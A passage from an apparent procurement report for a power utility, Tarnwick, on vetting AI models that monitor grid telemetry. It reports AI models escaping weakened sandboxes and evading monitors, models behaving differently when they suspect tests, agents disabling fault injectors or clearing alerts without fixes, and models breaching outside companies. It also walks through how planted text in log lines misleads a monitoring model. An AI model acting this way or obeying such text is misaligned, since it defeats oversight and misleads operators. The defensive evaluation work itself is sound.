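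A sandbox test in the November 2026 card is relevant to Tarnwick's later plans. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

The improvement is large, but a current model still exploits a security gap in about one scenario in thirty, so Tarnwick should close the gaps rather than rely on the model not to exploit them. The 3.1 percent figure is not the chance that Tarnwick's model will misuse a password on a given night, because Anthropic chose the scenarios and weakened the sandbox, and Tarnwick's model would at first have no tool except the ticket system.

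### Government tests, and models that suspect a test

Government institutes also test some models before release. The UK's AISI runs its own tests and has no model to sell, but the version it tests often differs somewhat from the one a customer will get. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off in one of its experiments.

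In that experiment, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused.

AISI's 45 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3.1 percent, because AISI measured how often the model could get out unnoticed when it tried, whereas Anthropic measured how often it strayed during its work. Tarnwick needs both numbers because the lower one applies to an ordinary night, while the higher one is closer to the risk on a night when an outsider has taken control of the model through planted text.

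In its tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI also found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This finding weakens most test results, including AISI's own.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, just as a restaurant may when the inspector telephones ahead. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the model suspects a test in 96 of them. It behaves well in all 96 and badly in two of the other four, so the published failure rate is 2 percent. In a control room, where nothing might make the model suspect a test, the rate could be 50 percent. The example is deliberately extreme, but Tarnwick could not tell from the published rate alone whether the model behaves this way or fails 2 percent of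 the time everywhere.

Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, and it might have the same suspicion in a real control room and behave well there too. Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, at 3.3 percent. If suspicion alone explained Mythos 5.2's low score, the difference between the two would probably be bigger.

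Still, AI developers and testers take seriously the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how this awareness affects what models do. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limit of its argument that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test is also an incomplete check. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

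For Tarnwick, this makes bad test results more informative than good ones. A model that misbehaves when it suspects a test will probably also misbehave in the control room, when it doesn't suspect one. A good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave there, unless the test resembles Tarnwick's ordinary work.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators are in principle independent of the developer, but their agreement with it determines how much they can see. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has worked with Anthropic under several kinds of agreement, and the depth of the resulting evidence varied widely.

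METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for either exercise. Both assessed how far the model could speed up AI research, so the results would not help anyone decide whether to trust a summary of transformer alarms.

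The access became much deeper in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few preset categories, such as customers' data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

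Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published three weeks later. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. Readers of the public version therefore get METR's judgement but cannot check much of the reasoning.

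A buyer can judge an evaluator's independence partly by whether it publicly disagrees with the company it evaluates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

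OpenAI used to control outside testers more tightly. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it quoted contracts that required testers to get written approval before publishing. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access as well. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations, but critics thought the terms fell well short of the promise. One critic told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

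In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire given below.

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing and internal use | Six staff for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently. |
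| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement. |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six unpaid weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally. |
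| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. |

Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer will see less of it.

Transluce's report is likely to be the most useful to Tarnwick. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing on internal models, so everything it publishes will be about models that customers can buy. Transluce will also state which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo and METR will spend much of their time on models in training, so their findings will be more informative about OpenAI than about its product.

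### The Hugging Face incident

How a developer handles its unreleased models also matters to customers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to complete a task. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, summarises the account OpenAI gave on 18 August. The company had paused some work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. It then introduced stricter sandboxes, network isolation and continuous security testing, slowed its testing, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

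OpenAI's containment was too weak to stop the model from reaching another company's systems. This does not show that a released model with no internet access would do the same from Tarnwick's control room. The incident matters more for Tarnwick's data, which would be held on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider. Tarnwick should find out what separates those computers from the ones running unreleased models.

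OpenAI's response was substantial, and customers have had few comparable accounts from other suppliers. The new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. That timing deserves a follow-up question, because the models in Booz Allen's laboratory reached industrial controls in just over half that time.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the finished product could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking work as an embedded evaluator. But the argument is right, because tests of a released model cannot show how securely the developer ran earlier versions.

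Other organisations have had similar failures. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and gave the recent disclosures as a reason. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents run by AISI, the UK government's testing body, took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of them.

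Tarnwick should not reject a bidder merely for disclosing an incident. A developer that runs capable models at scale and reports no incidents may have excellent containment, or it may have missed incidents because its logs are poor.

### Outside auditors and certificates

More formal checks are coming. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard.

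The word "auditor" may also mean quite different things. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. None of the four covers how the company handles customers' data. Bidders may also cite the US executive order on AI of 2 June 2026. The order itself is not evidence about a product, so Tarnwick should ask bidders for the resulting test report or certificate, with the date and the model version.

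*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, outlines what a stronger system might look like. It draws on expert interviews and a study of seven security compliance schemes in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such schemes depend on a capable body in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The report sketches three schemes for AI developers and a fourth option in which companies regulate themselves.

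1. Government-enforced standards would apply to every high-risk developer. Officials would inspect sites and try to break in, and could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues expect the highest security from this scheme and the heaviest burden on industry.
2. Authorisation for federal use would apply only to developers that want to sell to the US government. Outside assessors would audit them periodically, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data.
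3. Industry certification would be voluntary. Outside auditors would check each member, and a public register would list those that passed.
4. Under self-regulation, companies would choose their own practices and the government would help with advice and intelligence. Mitch and colleagues rate this lowest for both security and compliance.

The Accord has verification and will soon have requirements, but its enforcement is weak because it is voluntary. It therefore falls between self-regulation and industry certification. Federal authorisation would probably be the most convenient of RAND's schemes for a buyer like Tarnwick, because the required security level would depend on how sensitive the customer's data is. A utility could ask for the "high" level and attach the authorisation to its CIP-013 file.

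Tarnwick could learn from a good audit of a developer whether the company controls its employees' access, finds and reports break-ins, and protects its models from theft. The audit would not show whether the model interprets a substation alarm correctly or whether planted text in a log would mislead it. It would also reveal little about the settings Tarnwick chooses, which belong in an audit of the operator. Any audit covers a past period, while a developer may replace its model several times a year.

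### What telemetry gives away

An outsider can learn very little from a single alarm, but much more from a month of logs. The logs contain the names and addresses of devices, and their software versions, which an attacker can compare with published lists of flaws. They also show who logs in at what hours, when crews do maintenance, and which alarms the staff habitually ignore.

Engineers' questions can be even more revealing. Someone who asks whether a known flaw affects the relays at a certain substation, and whether the fix can wait until March, reveals a possible weakness, its location and how long it may go unfixed. A good answer from the model may be the most sensitive text of all, because an intruder who obtained it would not have to read through the source material.

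Before any data leaves its network, Tarnwick can use software to remove passwords and replace device names with codes, keeping the key to those codes in-house. This reduces the exposure, but traffic patterns may still show which site is the control centre. If the software also hides a transformer's make and age, the model lacks facts needed to explain the fault.

### Retention settings and a test with tracking tokens

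Suppliers usually respond to concerns about data by offering a retention setting, which controls how long they store what a customer sends. "Zero data retention" generally means that the supplier doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has replied. Depending on the contract, there may be exceptions for suspected misuse or legal demands, and the setting may not apply to a reseller or cloud company between the customer and the supplier. It also doesn't stop an intruder from reading the data while the supplier is processing it.

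Zero retention also means that the supplier cannot help reconstruct what the model read at the time of an incident. Tarnwick will need to keep its own copy of every prompt and answer, and the EU subsidiary may have to keep logs for six months anyway.

A customer normally cannot see whether a supplier has deleted anything. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) and his colleagues tried to find out from the outside by seeding two million AI prompts with canary tokens. A canary token is a unique piece of bait, such as a web address or password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If somebody uses it, its owner gets an alert and can tell which text leaked. The researchers found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and cases in which zero-retention settings had been ignored.

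The publisher is the security vendor Dragos, whose business benefits from the conclusion that customers need this kind of monitoring. An alert shows that a person or program read the text and acted on it, but telling a thief from an automatic scanner that follows every link may take more work. A lack of alerts is even weaker evidence, because a careful thief can read a prompt and leave the bait alone. The two million figure counts prompts, and one breach can expose any number of them, so Tarnwick cannot use the three breaches to estimate the odds that its own supplier will leak.

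Even so, the study gives good reason not to accept a retention setting as proof of deletion. Tarnwick can also copy the method cheaply during the trial period by switching on zero retention, sending the supplier invented logs that contain Tarnwick's own tokens, and checking whether any trigger. The security staff should leave the tokens in place after the purchase, since a supplier's practices can change.

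### Questions for the supplier

A developer can reasonably refuse to answer some questions. It need not explain its model's architecture to a power company, and it may want a confidentiality agreement before it discusses its network. Tarnwick should put the following questions to each bidder in writing and include the answers it relies on in the contract.

| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
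|---|---|
| Which model version and safeguards would we get, and which did your published tests use? | The supplier cannot say, or it changes versions without notice and keeps no record of which one answered. |
| Who outside the company has tested the model, who chose the tests, and what did you remove from the results? | Nobody has tested it, or the evaluators may not disclose that the supplier removed anything. |
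| Have your models acted outside a test environment in the past year, and what separates those environments from customers' data? | The supplier will not discuss it even under a confidentiality agreement, or cannot describe any separation. |
| Which auditor's report covers the service we are buying, and for what period? | The only report covers a different service, and the supplier will not commission or share another. |
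| Who can open our data, including subcontractors and staff who review misuse? | The supplier has no list of these people, so the US subsidiary could not meet CIP-004 for protected information. |
| How long do you keep prompts, answers and backups, and do you train models on them? | The supplier trains on them, or its only promise is a setting that it can change on its own. |
| May we plant tracking tokens in our data? | The contract forbids it, and the supplier offers no other proof of deletion. |
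| How soon will you tell us about a breach of our data? | There is no fixed deadline. |

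## Testing whether the model detects real faults and attacks

A supplier's answers can be enough to rule out a model, but only a test on Tarnwick's own telemetry can show whether the model interprets the company's alarms correctly. Tarnwick's engineers plan to replay past incidents, inject faults into a copy of the system, run the model alongside the staff without letting it act, and compare its findings with the existing alarms. Replay comes first because it is the cheapest step and lets them reject a poor model before anyone builds a test substation.

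### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, engineers give the model the telemetry from an old incident and ask what is wrong. They compare its answer with the ground truth, an independent record of what happened, such as the repair crew's report. The model must see only what the control room had at the time. A ticket closed the next day that names the failed part would reveal the answer.

The test incident must also be absent from the model's training data. A famous blackout makes a poor test because the training data probably includes the inquiry report. Public test sets have a similar weakness. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), for example, makes incident reports from five cloud systems freely available, so developers may train later models on them. The best test incidents for Tarnwick are ones that it never made public and that happened after the developer stopped collecting training data.

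In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a careful form of replay. They caused 754 faults in a running test system and saved its responses to the queries an engineer might make, so each model investigates the same incident but chooses what to look at. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object to such frozen records because a real system keeps changing during an investigation and a snapshot reduces the work to sorting logs. This objection is serious for a model that will make changes, but Tarnwick's model will at first only read exported data, which is close to what a snapshot provides.

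### Injecting faults into a copy of the system

Tarnwick has few past incidents, and most are of the same few kinds. So its engineers build a copy of a substation from spare relays and controllers, a simulated grid and the usual logging software, and deliberately cause faults in it. They might stop a cooling fan, make a temperature sensor stick at one value, or load a wrong setting into a relay. To imitate an attack, a tester could log in with a stolen password and change a controller's program without a ticket. The engineers know what actually happened in each test because they caused it.

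Clark and colleagues advise testers to inject the defect and not just its symptom. If a tester drops network traffic to imitate a broken switch, there is no broken switch for the model to find. Testers also need to hide the injection tool from the model. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, two influential test suites from 2025, an agent could find the program that caused the faults and turn it off. In ITBench, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

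A copy also has far fewer disturbances than a real control room. Clark and colleagues tested agents on faults with and without harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. The disturbances lowered diagnosis success for every agent they tested. The success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 72.6 to 62.6 percent. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the explanation they had settled on. Tarnwick should therefore inject its faults amid the harmless disturbances of an ordinary storm night.

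### Running the model alongside staff

In the third step, the model receives live telemetry and writes its findings to a file that the shift staff cannot see. If they could see it, they would act on it, and nobody could tell what they would have found on their own. Reviewers later compare the file with the staff's records.

A month of this gives a good estimate of false alarms, because nearly everything in the telemetry is harmless. But a month may contain only two or three real faults, so Tarnwick needs the injected faults to estimate how many the model finds.

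The test should compare the model with the existing alarms fault by fault. Suppose Tarnwick injects 60 faults. The alarms and the model both find 42, only the alarms find another 9, only the model finds another 6, and both miss 3. The alarms find more faults overall, 51 to the model's 48, but the model is still useful because it finds six that the alarms miss. The nine faults that only the alarms find do no harm as long as staff keep watching the alarm list, but they become dangerous if staff read only the model's summaries.

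### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe a detector:

- The detection rate is the share of real faults or attacks that it reports.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly reports.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

Suppliers often quote the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but precision, the share of alarms that are real, determines how much of the staff's checking is spent on false alarms. Suppose Tarnwick's networks produce 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. A model with a 95 percent detection rate flags 19 of the 20. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless events. Only 19 of its 1,019 alarms are real, so its precision is under 2 percent. At three minutes per alarm, staff would need 51 hours to check one day's alarms.

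The model's precision is low because only 1 in 50,000 events is malicious, a share known as the base rate. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless events, the same model would raise 950 true alarms and one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9 percent. A precision figure therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the mix of events in the test.

| Change to the model or process | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
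|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| A second check keeps 95% of true alarms and removes 95% of false ones | 18 | 50 | 26% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, which makes little difference. The second check could be a frontier model that reviews only the alarms from a cheaper tool, so it would not have to process a million events a day. The calculation assumes the two tools make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same unusual but harmless backup job, the second check removes fewer false alarms than the table shows.

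Tarnwick can also count intrusions instead of events. Suppose the 20 malicious events belong to four intrusions of five events each. Staff need only one alarm per intrusion, so Tarnwick can make the model less sensitive to reduce false alarms. A model that detected 60 percent of malicious events would miss all five events of an intrusion about 1 percent of the time if its misses were independent. Events in one intrusion often resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher.

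### How many trials a claim needs

A model that finds every fault in a test may still miss faults later, because a model that misses 1 percent of faults would often find all 50 in a 50-fault test. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding all *n* faults in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. A model with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding all *n* faults.

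Claiming a failure rate below 1 percent therefore requires about 300 trials without a failure, about 475 with one failure, or about 630 with two. By the same rule, Tarnwick needs about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm to claim a false alarm rate below 0.01 percent. The parallel run will easily supply that many events, but 300 attacks are much harder to find. If Tarnwick can devise only 60 distinct attacks and the model detects them all, Tarnwick can claim a miss rate below 5 percent but no lower.

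The rule holds only if the trials are independent, so that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Replaying the same fan failure 300 times is close to a single trial, because a model that understands it once will probably understand it again. Forty alarms from one storm are not independent trials either. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeating tasks can leave a result uncertain even when there are many attempts. It made 480 attempts at each of five reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. Success rose by 4.6 percentage points from the lowest setting to the highest, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, because those attempts covered only 20 tasks.

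The trials must also match the conditions the model will monitor. A clean record on summer telemetry is weak evidence of how the model will perform in an ice storm. If the engineers reword their instructions after each failure and rerun the same cases, they are tuning the model to those cases. They should set the pass mark beforehand and keep some cases back for a final run. The result applies only to the version they tested, so they should test again after an update.

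### What AI agents have achieved on fault diagnosis

Researchers have tested AI agents on fault diagnosis mainly in Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across many servers. A typical test application is an online shop built from dozens of small programs, where a fault in one causes errors in others. The agent must find the root cause, the component where the fault began.

Jha et al. (2025) reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved only 11.4 percent of reliability incidents. *AIOpsLab* (2025) split each incident into separate detection, location, diagnosis and repair tasks. Clark and colleagues think this separation is unrealistic because earlier evidence shapes later decisions in a real incident. They also found that problems from these two suites were now fairly easy for strong agents.

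Newer tests are harder. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 recorded incidents, each run three times. A model scores zero on a run if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so guessing widely lowers the score. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools 90 cases from eight public datasets. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) most closely resembles a working control room. Its agents received a continuous stream of alerts while about 60 faults arrived over an hour, roughly six at a time.

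| Test | Task | Newest models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Diagnose 90 problems in a live system | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, or 62.6% with disturbances |
| Wang and colleagues | Name the component and type of fault in replayed incidents | GPT-5, GLM-5.1 | 78% on one application, 68% on the other |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | List every root cause and nothing else | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
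| Bi and colleagues | Name the component at fault | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 87% |
| Tian and colleagues | Group alerts, locate faults and repair them | GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Fu and colleagues | Repair 20 faults under live traffic | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | 64.3% |

Researchers have tested recent frontier models on only some of these tasks. Three of the tests included GPT-6 Astra, but only the repair test included Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came out after the October studies. The newest model is not always the best. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first, and GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

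Bi and colleagues told each model when the incident had happened, so the 87 percent score measures diagnosis after somebody else has noticed a problem. The score is still much higher than those of older statistical and causal methods without a language model, which named the right component first in 6 to 39 percent of the same cases.

Bi and colleagues also found that models did better when they chose what to examine. On three mid-priced models, simple set-ups that allowed this scored 65 to 77 percent, while published agents with more prescribed procedures scored 16 to 53 percent. One of those agents never checks the logs if its selected procedure has no log step. In one case, the decisive clue was a log line about refused connections, which a model given a package of evidence found in a single call.

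Tian and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Their best method used fixed rules to group the alerts and then called a model once for the diagnosis. It linked 78 percent of faults to the right alerts and located 49 percent. A rule-based program with no AI linked 66 percent and located 36 percent, and beat most of the AI agents overall. The agents had under two minutes per round and used cheaper models, which may explain some of the difference. As faults accumulated, several agents mostly wrote more reports, which would add to the workload of a busy control room. For Tarnwick, a sensible design to try first would group alarms by rule and let the model investigate each group freely.

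None of these results comes from a power grid, and none measures how well a model detects an intruder. In the test closest to an equipment fault, Clark and colleagues simulated read errors from a failing disk. The two agents whose runs they describe blamed the application's code every time and never proposed checking the disk. An agent that makes the same mistake at Tarnwick might search the monitoring software for a bug while a transformer overheats.

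### Invented causes and changing answers

A model asked for a cause tends to supply one. *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial diagnosis product, describes an agent that reported an incident in a healthy system. The agent did better once the product could report explicitly that there was no active root cause. Fu and colleagues cite another test in which the weakest model gave an implausible root cause in 40 percent of its reports. Tarnwick's test therefore needs many cases with no fault, and the instructions should allow "nothing is wrong" and "the data do not show the cause" as answers.

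A model can also reach the correct answer with too little evidence. Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator would have to establish in each case and checked whether the model had looked them up. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without all the necessary evidence in 33.1 percent of cases on one application and 29.4 percent on the other. An engineer relying on such an answer cannot tell whether it was a lucky guess. Clark and colleagues found that agents fixed 22 to 62 percent of the problems they had misdiagnosed, so a successful repair does not prove that the agent understood the problem either.

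Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Suppose Tarnwick runs each of 100 incidents five times and the model is right 80 percent of the time. If it gets every incident right in about four runs out of five, taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 94 percent, as long as the errors are independent. But the model may instead get 80 incidents right every time and 20 wrong every time. Taking the majority would then change nothing, and staff should learn which 20 incidents to handle without the model. Tarnwick should therefore record the results for each incident as well as the average.

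Asking the model to think for longer helps less. Bi and colleagues found that more reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few points at most, and the model took up to seven times as long.

### Locating the error in a diagnosis

When the model gets an incident wrong, engineers need to know whether it never saw the evidence, lost it during the diagnosis or misread it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines 5,000 diagnosis runs step by step. Successful agents generally stayed with the components that the fault affected and used the evidence they retrieved. Failed agents more often left those components or did not use decisive evidence. A prototype checker based on these failures raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in 14 set-ups.

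Ordinary logs often record too little for this work. They include the model's prompts and tool calls but miss much of what happens in between. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a collection of agent failures in which the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2 percent of the time. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model write a record whenever information moves, for example from a log into the prompt, from the prompt into a shorter summary, or from a summary into long-term memory. Each record gives the source, a digital fingerprint of what went in and came out, and the result of any check. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous record, which exposes tampering, and the model cannot edit any of the records.

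Suppose a shift note says that a crew has switched off line 12 for repairs. The software shortens the night's notes to save space and drops that sentence, and the model then reports an unexplained outage on line 12. Engineers who saw only the report might conclude that the model cannot read alarms. The records would show that the software received the note but left it out of the summary, so the engineers should change the summarising step and keep the model. Such losses are common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarising software kept an average of only 17 percent of the user's constraints.

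In their own trial, on 240 runs with planted faults, the researchers used these records to locate root causes and find violations that ordinary logs did not show. Tarnwick could build a simple version by saving the input and output of every stage, which it needs to do anyway if the supplier keeps nothing.

### Why operators need to see their OT networks first

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that operators should install monitoring made for OT before they add AI, because automated decisions would make incidents even harder to explain afterwards. Lee reports that industrial companies with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry.

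Lee heads Dragos, which sells this monitoring, and companies that pay for it probably also have larger security teams, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Regardless of those figures, Tarnwick cannot establish the ground truth for a test without records from inside the OT network.

Suppose an intruder spent last March inside a substation network and nobody noticed, so the engineers include March in the replay as a quiet month. A model that detects the intruder is marked down for a false alarm, and Tarnwick buys a worse model that got a perfect score because it raised no alarm. Running more trials would not correct this, because every replay repeats the same wrong label.

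Even purpose-built datasets contain many unusable cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, most often because the period before the fault was not clean or because the telemetry showed no sign of the fault. Tarnwick's old tickets are unlikely to be better. Two engineers should label each incident independently, using relay records and crew reports, and leave out any they cannot agree on. They should also investigate a sample of the model's apparent false alarms, in case some were real faults or attacks. The test cannot include substations without monitoring, so its results do not apply to them.

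## Testing whether hostile text in the logs can mislead the model

Replays and injected faults measure how well the model reads telemetry that nobody has manipulated. But the logs also contain an intruder's requests, usernames and addresses, and the model reads them along with everything else. A model that diagnoses every broken fan correctly may still mistake an intrusion for approved maintenance because the intruder chose a username that suggests it. Tarnwick therefore needs a second kind of test, in which people try to deceive the model.

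### From a web request to a misleading summary

An attacker can get text in front of a monitoring model by doing something that fails, such as a login attempt, because servers record failed logins and odd requests for investigators. With an ordinary chatbot, he has to put the text in a web page or document and wait for someone to open it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) notes that a single request can contain both the break-in attempt and text meant to excuse it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes the same problem in cloud storage, where whoever requests a file chooses the name that appears in the log, and the provider has to copy that name exactly to keep accurate records.

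Suppose an outsider goes after the website where Tarnwick's customers report power cuts.

1. He requests a page whose address contains a database command, hoping the site will hand over customer records. After the command he adds text that looks like the end of a log entry, followed by a finding that the entry is harmless.
2. The site has no such page and returns an error. The web server writes a log line with the time and the sender's network address, which it supplies itself, and the page address, which the outsider wrote.
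3. Other software copies the line unchanged into Tarnwick's central log store.
4. At six in the morning, the monitoring software puts the night's web entries into a prompt, under a request for a summary, and sends it to the model.
5. The model receives the request and the entries as one run of text. It takes the imitation ending for a real one, and the outsider's finding for the result of an earlier check.
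6. The summary reports routine web traffic. An engineer reads it and moves on.

The line is still in the log store, and an engineer who read it would recognise the database command at once. Pandey and Bhujang saw nearly the same result in their tests, when a model described an obvious database attack as routine traffic.

Much OT telemetry gives an outsider less room to insert text, because a reading from something like a temperature sensor is just a number. But Tarnwick's model will also read usernames, device names, ticket descriptions and shift notes, and a false statement in any of those can change how it explains the numbers.

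### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and added planted text to one field of every malicious entry. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. It had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text was of four kinds:

- A direct order tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
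- A false claim of authority poses as a note from someone in charge, such as a security manager who has already approved the entry.
- Imitated formatting copies the marks that separate one part of a prompt from another, or the layout of a finished analysis, so that the outsider's text seems to come from the monitoring software.
- A disguised order looks like encoded data, which may get it past a keyword filter.

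They tested each kind of hostile text against four set-ups. The first had no defence. In the second, they marked every field and told the model that field contents were untrusted data. In the third, they added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. In the fourth, they kept the marked fields, dropped the filter and restricted the model's output to a fixed set of answers. With four kinds of text, four set-ups and three tasks, there were 48 conditions. The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the attack worked, first with no defence and then with fixed answers, which was the strongest defence on average.

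| Planted text | Labelling | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% | 9%, then 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68%, then 33% | 49%, then 24% | 34%, then 20% |
| Imitated formatting | 17%, then 16% | 96%, then 38% | 39%, then 10% |
| Disguised order | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

Averaged over all tests, attacks succeeded 26.6 percent of the time with no defence and 11.8 percent of the time with fixed answers. The second average makes the defence look more effective than it is, because two of the four kinds of hostile text hardly ever worked and an attacker would drop them. The other two kinds succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average under the same defence.

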